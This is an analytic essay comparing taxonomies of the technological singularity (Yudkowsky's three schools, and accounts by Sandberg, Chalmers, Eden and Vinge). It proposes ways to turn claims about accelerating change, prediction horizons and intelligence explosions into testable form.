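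New methods or extra chips can raise the pace of AI progress once without starting a self-sustaining loop, so a doubling of the pace does not by itself show that such a loop is under way. The best score on a general index of AI abilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This was long before Claude led a noticeable share of Anthropic's research, and it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the leading scores have risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic's rapid advances in early 2026 might be the start of an acceleration or the result of an unusually large increase in computing power for training.

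The clearest test would keep the number of chips and human staff constant, let AI do a growing share of the research, and record how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If each doubling took less time than the last, AI would be causing the acceleration. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but they could estimate AI's effect from good records. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would directly measure how much a shortage of chips slows them down. Ord would also record how long each round of improvement takes.

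Even excellent data could not show that progress was on course to become infinite on some date, because growth can be faster than exponential and still finite on every date. This would be the case if AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued. The practical danger does not depend on whether progress would become infinite. As Ord notes, if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stopped rising, society would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

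## Turning the three schools into precise, testable claims

In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that the three schools' core claims all support each other, while their strong claims all tend to contradict each other. He gave one example of a contradiction but no argument that the core claims support each other. He was mostly right on both points, but some of the links are much stronger than others, and two of the strong claims could both be true.

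### How far the core claims support each other

The closest link is between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The core claim about the explosion is that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds will help produce even smarter ones. The core claim about the horizon includes a prediction that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, so someone who accepts both claims can conclude that this loop will start. The loop also makes the horizon more plausible, because minds produced by many rounds of improvement would probably change a great deal, even if one mind slightly cleverer than any human changed little.

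Accelerating change supports the other two claims mainly on timing: if technology speeds up its own progress, the tools for building smarter minds should arrive sooner than they would at a steady pace. This support is weak, because transport, medicine and energy could all improve faster and faster for a century without anyone building a smarter mind. The other two claims give better support to accelerating change, since minds that design better computers and then run on them would be a clear case of technology speeding up its own progress.

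Not everyone who expects a singularity relies on acceleration. In the comments on an essay by the transhumanist philosopher Max More, a reader pointed out that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1 and 1.7 per cent a year. That slowdown is real, but the reader went too far in adding that growth was always faster in the earlier of any two neighbouring periods since 1950. Productivity grew faster between 1990 and 2005 than in the 15 years before. In reply, More agreed that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, but said that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead. Someone who gives this reply can still believe in an intelligence explosion, but can no longer cite past acceleration as evidence for it.

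When claims support each other, people are also tempted to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a reader puts the odds of superintelligence this century at 1 to 1, then learns that research at AI companies is moving twice as fast as before. If that news is twice as likely if superintelligence is coming this century as if it isn't, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. But if the reader counts the news three times, as a sign of acceleration, of an approaching horizon and of self-improvement, and doubles the odds each time, they end up at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

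### Where the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Suppose that AI able to design its own chips arrives in 2030, when computing speed is doubling every two years. At that pace, speed will double 34.5 times by 2099, rising about 24-billion-fold. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the designers run on the faster chips. Speed then grows without limit as 2034 approaches, while doubling every two years would have raised it only fourfold by that date.

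Factories would prevent speed from becoming infinite in 2034, but the two forecasts still could not both be right about the same quantity. If the doubling time shrinks in the same way but stops at three months, speed reaches the 24-billion-fold level in 2041, 58 years earlier than in the other forecast.

The accelerating change and intelligence explosion schools conflict because they assume different curves. The strong claim of the accelerating change school is only that the curves are "typically" exponential, so someone could accept both the smoothness and the explosion by fitting a smooth curve that reaches infinity in finite time, as in Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky also left room for this by writing that an explosion would not *necessarily* follow a smooth exponential path.

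The strong claim that technological change follows predictable curves conflicts more directly with the strong claim that the future is unpredictable, because the first allows forecasts that the second rules out. Even a forecast of computing speed in 2099 may depend on what superhuman minds do, since by then they may be the ones deciding whether to build faster computers. The forecast therefore contradicts the claim that the future is *absolutely* unpredictable, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that people cannot predict particular decisions.

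A forecaster can also avoid the contradiction by extrapolating trends until smarter-than-human minds arrive and treating what follows as unpredictable. Vinge did this in 1993, when he based his date for superhuman intelligence largely on the hardware trend but thought that people's models would fail after it arrived.

Yudkowsky did not argue for a conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. It can be reconstructed as follows:

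1. Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds arrive.
2. After they arrive, minds will keep improving until they are superintelligent.
3. Anyone with good reason to assert step 2 can predict something about that world.
4. Therefore, if step 1 is true, nobody has good reason to assert step 2.

Step 2 could still be true even if the conclusion is correct. Suppose somebody announces that tomorrow's winning lottery number is 7 and that nobody can know the winning number. The number may well turn out to be 7, but the speaker had no justification for saying so. Similarly, an explosion could happen even if nobody was justified in predicting it. This conflict is therefore the weakest of the three. It also disappears if the horizon begins only when minds become superintelligent, because the explosion is over by then.

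Some tension remains even if the horizon covers only particular decisions. An intelligence explosion requires minds in each generation to decide to build smarter successors. If each of 20 generations has a 95 per cent chance of deciding to do so, the chance that all 20 do is only 36 per cent. The forecast is much more likely to be right if many minds can make the decision. With ten independent minds in each generation, each only 50 per cent likely to build a successor, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one does so in all 20 generations. People can therefore forecast an explosion without predicting any one mind, provided that there are many minds and they do not all think alike, as copies of a single system might.

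### Meanings that fall outside the schools

Sandberg treats the same three ideas as the major groupings, and credits Bostrom with noting them in 1998, nine years before Yudkowsky's essay. Bostrom called them verticality, unpredictability and superintelligence. By the last he meant that such minds will exist, whereas Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion also explains how they come to exist. Sandberg's full list has nine meanings:

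| Meaning | What it refers to | Nearest school |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Accelerating change |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes new technology quicker to develop | Accelerating change |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Intelligence explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Such minds come to exist, by any route | Part of two schools |
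| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | Event horizon |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes a new form of organisation | None |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings bigger gains and less stability, until a crisis | None |
| Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | None |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a definite date | None |

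A phase transition is a change in how the parts of a system fit together. Single cells once joined into bodies, in which each cell specialises and depends on the whole, and some theorists expect humans to join into a larger organism similarly. That could happen slowly, predictably and without any machine smarter than a person. Sandberg also counts Hanson's growth modes as phase transitions, which would make the arrivals of farming and industry singularities too.

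One model that Sandberg classes under complexity disasters comes from a study of cities. Larger cities produce more wealth and more inventions per person, so they grow faster than exponentially until they run short of resources. To avoid collapse, they must keep finding innovations that lift the limit. The time between innovations shrinks in proportion to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of a cycle and β measures how strongly output rises with size. If β is 1.2, a city 32 times as large has half as long to find its next innovation. The singularity in this model is a deadline that each innovation postpones, and it doesn't require anyone to become smarter.

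Some versions of the singularity as an inflection point have consequences, although Yudkowsky dismissed an old one because nothing followed from it. Modis's S-curve implies that change will slow down from now on. D. J. LePoire sorted events in the history of physics into subfields, such as optics and quantum mechanics, and fitted an S-curve centred on 1925. If the fit is right, physics passed its singularity, in this sense, a century ago. The inflection-point view has evidence and a conclusion, and it contradicts the accelerating change school, so a complete typology should include it.

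Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity may be local, with one small group racing ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It may also happen at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. The three schools don't specify the scope or the speed, so one believer in an intelligence explosion may expect a single laboratory to produce superintelligence in a week, while another may expect the world's industries to do it in 40 years.

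*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) also distinguishes the sudden emergence of artificial general intelligence from an "explosive aftermath", in which its abilities change suddenly once it exists. People often combine the two. Engineers could take 30 years to reach human-level AI by small steps and then see it improve a thousandfold in a year, or they could reach it in one surprising leap and make little progress afterwards. Yudkowsky's third school makes a claim only about the aftermath.

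### Chalmers's three senses and Eden's three ingredients

Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's taxonomy useful but distinguishes three different senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he considers the core meaning, is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

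Unlike the three schools, his division separates explosions that stop at some high level from those that never stop. But the loose sense combines rapid change with unpredictability, which Yudkowsky had good reason to keep apart because either can occur without the other. Nor does each of the three senses include the one before it. A slow intelligence explosion whose every step people foresaw would be a singularity in the moderate sense but not in the loose one.

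Chalmers's paper also distinguishes between explosions of intelligence and speed, and a footnote mentions a third kind, a "population explosion", in which the number of AI systems that do AI research rises rapidly. A forecaster who predicts that "AI" will explode could mean any of the three, and each may need different resources. For example, twice as many AI researchers need about twice as many chips, unless the software becomes more efficient.

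Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluded that every careful account includes the same three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In Eden's formula, a claim that lacks any of these is not about a singularity. Yudkowsky's schools, by contrast, make different claims, and a person may accept one and reject another.

The formula is stricter than the one Eden had used before. The introductory chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) described the singularity as "an event or phase" that would radically change civilisation and perhaps human nature. In a footnote to the later report, Eden explains that the earlier definition left out superintelligence because it seemed to be implied. Thorstad follows the earlier version, which does not require superintelligence. If cheap robots with no more than human intelligence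 made the world economy double every month, that would be a singularity under Thorstad's wording but not under Eden's later one.

Both versions exclude some cases that other writers include. The strong claim about the event horizon doesn't specify a growing quantity. Sandberg's "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line past the human level, involves superintelligence and a break but no acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the break. He measures the evolution of galaxies, animals and machines by how much energy flows through each gram every second, and finds no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones. Eden considers this a powerful counterargument. It is powerful against the word "singularity", but a change that is minor on a cosmic scale can still be disastrous for those living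 through it, as the extinction of the dinosaurs was.

"Discontinuity" has two meanings in Eden's report. One is a turning point in history, which may last hours or decades. The other is an event horizon past which people cannot foresee what will happen. An event can be a turning point even if everybody saw it coming, so these should be separate claims. The formula also doesn't require a loop, because people might reach superintelligence without one.

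Eden's most useful addition is the distinction between the AI scenario, in which machines become superintelligent, and the IA (intelligence amplification) scenario, in which people become superintelligent by merging with technology. Yudkowsky's schools also cover human enhancement, and his main example of the loop is people with brain-computer interfaces designing better ones. But he puts enhancement in the same class as AI, although the two would probably proceed very differently. A company can install a new version of a program in every data centre within hours, while a new brain implant requires surgery and years of trials.

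Eden calls the AI scenario often dystopian and the IA scenario usually utopian. These labels describe what writers have tended to expect and are a poor guide to what would happen. According to Eden's own report, a superintelligence could be lethally indifferent to ordinary humans whether it is artificial or posthuman. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and enhanced people might be just as careless about everyone else.

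### Why the schools sort claims better than people

The essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute names advocates for each school: Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler for accelerating change; Vinge for the event horizon; and Good and Yudkowsky himself for the intelligence explosion. The attribution to Good fits best. His argument uses no growth curve, and he did not use one to forecast an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

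Vinge fits less well. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he quotes Good's argument, says that Good "captured the essence of the runaway", and restates the argument as the claim that smarter minds would drive faster progress, which could include creating still smarter minds in still less time. But the essay describes the essence of the singularity in two ways, once as "superhumanity" and once as the "intellectual runaway". A world with one superhuman mind that never built another would have superhumanity without the runaway.

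Five years later, Vinge no longer included the runaway in his definition. In his responses to critics, which Hanson collected, he reduced his view to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and he made the milder claim that progress would then be harder to understand. He now treated near-vertical growth as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and stressed that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. His 1998 view is therefore a better example of the event horizon school than his 1993 view.

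Kurzweil also draws on all three ideas. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, an exchange published five years before Yudkowsky's essay (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More offered three definitions: a wall that blocks prediction, a runaway acceleration in which AI leaves humans behind, and a surge of progress that carries people into a posthuman condition without any infinite rate of change. Kurzweil preferred the surge because it fits exponential growth. But he added that growth might *look* infinite to someone who could not keep up, which is a horizon for unenhanced people. He also expected people to enhance themselves with technology and so become better able to understand change. Together with his view that each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, this comes close to the core claim of the intelligence explosion school.

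Kurzweil mistakenly thought that a wall implies infinite change. Max More had already described a better version, in which the limit of prediction is a horizon that moves forward with time. If people in 2020 could see 30 years ahead, to 2050, accelerating progress may let people in 2030 see only 25 years ahead, but that still takes them to 2055. Yudkowsky's typology has no place for this distinction, although it matters for planning, because a fixed wall makes plans for the world behind it pointless, while a moving horizon only requires revising them more often.

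Yudkowsky's early work does not fit neatly into his own school either. His 1996 argument started from a regular doubling of computing speed, which is an assumption of the accelerating change school.

In 1998 Hanson asked a mailing list only about Vinge's concept, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky objected that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, and said that he himself was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Neither method works well, because a person can hold several claims and change them, as Vinge did, and nobody can tell which future event counts as Earth's singularity without first describing it. A better method is to state a claim, list who has defended it and when, and let the same person appear under several claims.

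### The three claims in testable form

In the same discussion, Hanson made one such claim testable. Vinge had argued that faster simulations would bring much faster progress. Hanson restated this as a general rule, that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved, and checked it against economic growth. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. In the last century, computers had become much faster while growth had hardly changed.

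Vinge could reply that faster processors matter only once they can do research without people, and Hanson's figures do not count against that narrower rule. The restatement was still useful, because the narrower rule is clearer and specifies when the faster progress should begin.

The table applies the same treatment to all three schools.

| | Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion |
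|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | A named measure of technology, such as calculations per dollar | Nothing has to grow; people's forecasts get worse | The ability of AI systems or enhanced people to improve their successors |
| What drives it | Existing technology helps people develop more | Minds smarter than any human make important decisions | Each improvement leads to further improvements |
| Shape | A smooth curve, exponential or faster | No particular curve; a drop in foresight, sudden or gradual | Gains that come faster and faster until limits slow them |
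| What people can forecast | Dates when the measure reaches a given level | Strong claim: nothing. Core claim: some outcomes, but fewer than before | That superintelligence follows; the date only if they know how long each round takes |
| Premises | The feedback outweighs rising difficulty; new methods replace exhausted ones; the measure tracks what people care about | Such minds arrive; they shape events; people cannot work out the results from the minds' goals and limits | AI can do the research; returns stay high enough; no shortage, ban or lack of motivation stops the loop |
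| What would count against it | The doubling time lengthens over several doublings, or dates fixed in advance are badly wrong | After such minds arrive, unaided people forecast as well as before | AI does nearly all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling takes longer than the last |

Yudkowsky distinguishes the three schools, states their core and strong claims, and demands that a thesis have premises and a conclusion. The requirement to name a quantity comes from Eden and Thorstad. The premises of the intelligence explosion come mainly from Chalmers and from the economists who study returns to research. No one in this literature sets out all six rows for all three schools. The last row in particular is a proposal, and members of the schools might well object to it.

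"Fair precision", in the strong claim about accelerating change, means little without a set tolerance. Suppose a forecast passes if its error is at most 20 per cent of the time between making it and the predicted date. Kurzweil's 2005 formula for the price of computing could then be off by up to 3.6 years for 2023. It fails for ordinary arithmetic, where it was off by about seven years, but just passes for the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use. The test would be fair only if Kurzweil had chosen the kind of arithmetic in 2005.

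The core claim must specify a period as well as a quantity, because acceleration over centuries and acceleration over decades are different claims. Change is certainly faster now than it was 5,000 years ago, and the figures for American productivity do not contradict that. But if productivity is the measure, they count against the claim that change in the United States has kept speeding up since 1950.

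Forecasting tournaments can test the horizon. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose unaided people score 0.15 on five-year forecasts before smarter-than-human minds arrive. The strong claim implies that they will do no better than 0.25 on similar questions afterwards. A later score of 0.20 would refute the strong claim but fit the core claim, while a score of 0.15 would count against both.

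The organisers should draw the questions at random from a list written before such minds arrive, so that no one can pick easy ones. They should also compare the result with the earlier trend, because forecasts may already be getting worse for other reasons, such as rapid change under human control.

A superintelligence might make the world *easier* to predict, for example by keeping prices stable and curing every disease on schedule. People's scores on this test would then improve even though they could not understand how it did so. Vinge's milder claim was about understanding, so it needs a separate test. Engineers could study a new device and its documentation for a year, then predict how it would behave after a specified change to its design. If they did about as well with devices designed by superhuman minds as with devices designed by people, that would be evidence against Vinge's claim.

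The main difficulty in testing the intelligence explosion claim is deciding when the test begins. A believer can explain any slow progress by saying that the loop has not started yet. The claim therefore needs a trigger, such as AI doing 95 per cent of AI research with only high-level supervision. If the five doublings in software efficiency after the trigger took 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 months on a fixed stock of chips, that would be strong evidence against a self-sustaining software loop, but it would not rule out loops that also improve the chips. If AI never reached the trigger, the test would not apply, and people would have to judge separately whether AI can do the research.

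### What past growth can and cannot test

Most arguments about the singularity cite historical curves, but Sandberg points out that these data probably can't support or refute the event horizon or the intelligence explosion. Using past growth to estimate a singularity assumes that it will result from a large-scale process already under way. That assumption fails if the singularity depends on minds that do not exist yet, because the process has not begun.

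A model by Moravec shows how completely a curve can hide what is coming. Let X be the world's knowledge and let computing speed be V = e^X. Human researchers without help from computers add to knowledge at a constant rate, so

dX/dt = 1

and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also do research, in proportion to their speed, then

dX/dt = 1 + V

For negative values of t, one solution is

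V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

This becomes infinite when t reaches zero. In the table, people alone would double computing speed every two years, and V = 1 means computers add as much to knowledge as people do.

| Years before the limit | V if only people do research | V if computers do research too |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
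| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The two columns differ by 0.1 per cent twenty years before the limit and by about 3 per cent ten years before it. No historical record of computing is accurate enough to detect differences this small. Moravec thought this model was far too optimistic about how much faster knowledge makes computers, and the infinity at the end is unrealistic. But the columns look alike for so long because computers do very little of the research until late, which would also be true in more cautious models.

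Records of research effort are more useful than growth curves because they give some evidence about the returns a loop would need, even though people did all the work. Sandberg's point therefore applies to graphs of how fast the world has changed, but not to all historical data.

Sandberg's survey also shows how unevenly researchers had covered the three schools by 2010. He labels each of 18 models and data sets with the meanings it fits. Fourteen have the label accelerating change, one has the prediction horizon, and none has the intelligence explosion. He considered the lack of intelligence explosion models perhaps the most important problem in the subject. Ord's work and the models of returns to research have since begun to fill that gap, but models of how far people could foresee a superhuman mind's effects are still rare.

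People can also look for early signs that a premise is true. In 1998 Vinge imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible. He thought the most likely explanation was that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same small gain and large software projects keep failing. He suggested watching how people build their most powerful systems. If they kept engineering software step by step, he would bet on this explanation. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming. He thought the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years.

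This was a good forecast. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out rule by rule, began to win major image recognition competitions in 2012, fourteen years later. The sign supports Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence is plausible. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress would then become hard to understand, and almost no evidence about how fast that progress would be.

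### The case against sorting the claims

There is no single correct way to divide the subject. Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Eden each divided it into three parts, but not the same three. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, lists versions that stress acceleration, self-improvement and unknowability. These closely match Yudkowsky's schools. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these writers knew one another's work. Chalmers, Sandberg and Eden all cite Yudkowsky's essay.

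Sorting people into the three schools can also be unhelpful in practice. Suppose one person expects a single company to reach superintelligence within days, another expects an intelligence explosion across the world economy over 40 years, and a third expects ordinary technology to accelerate for 40 years. The typology puts the first two in the same school. But the second and third could support the same policies on jobs, taxes and education, while the first wants inspectors in the company's data centres immediately. For a government, Sandberg's distinctions between local and global and between fast and slow may matter more than the school.

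Adding those distinctions makes the typology harder to use. Three schools, two sizes, four speeds and Eden's two scenarios give 48 combinations, many of which nobody has defended. In the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter proposed such a grid, with an axis for every assumption on which scenarios differ. Vinge liked the idea for the singularity and joked that almost every cell would have stories in it, but he noted that some scenario work benefits from using only three or four scenarios.

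Some of Vinge's statements were never meant as parts of one theory. He warned that the conjectures in his replies were inconsistent when taken together, and called this natural for scenarios. A planner may prepare for both a flood and a drought without believing that both will come. Contradictions between Vinge's scenarios therefore don't refute him. But he offered his two summary points as claims about what is plausible and what would follow.

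A more serious problem is that feedback loops too weak to cause an explosion alone may be strong enough together. A researcher who tested each loop separately could reject them all and wrongly rule out an explosion. The table therefore has to show which loops each test covers, because a failed test of the software loop should lower confidence in an explosion by less than a failed test of software, chips and factories together.

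The name of a school adds little once someone has stated the quantity, the cause and the test. According to AISafety.info, researchers who work on aligning AI no longer use the word "singularity" much. The names still help readers of older books and news reports work out which claim the writer is making. They also let people ask about one claim while leaving the others open. In a sentence quoted in the comments on his essay, More asks whether people could maintain "AC" while avoiding "IE" and "PH", which presumably stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. Someone who uses "singularity" for all three cannot ask this practical question about which research to allow.
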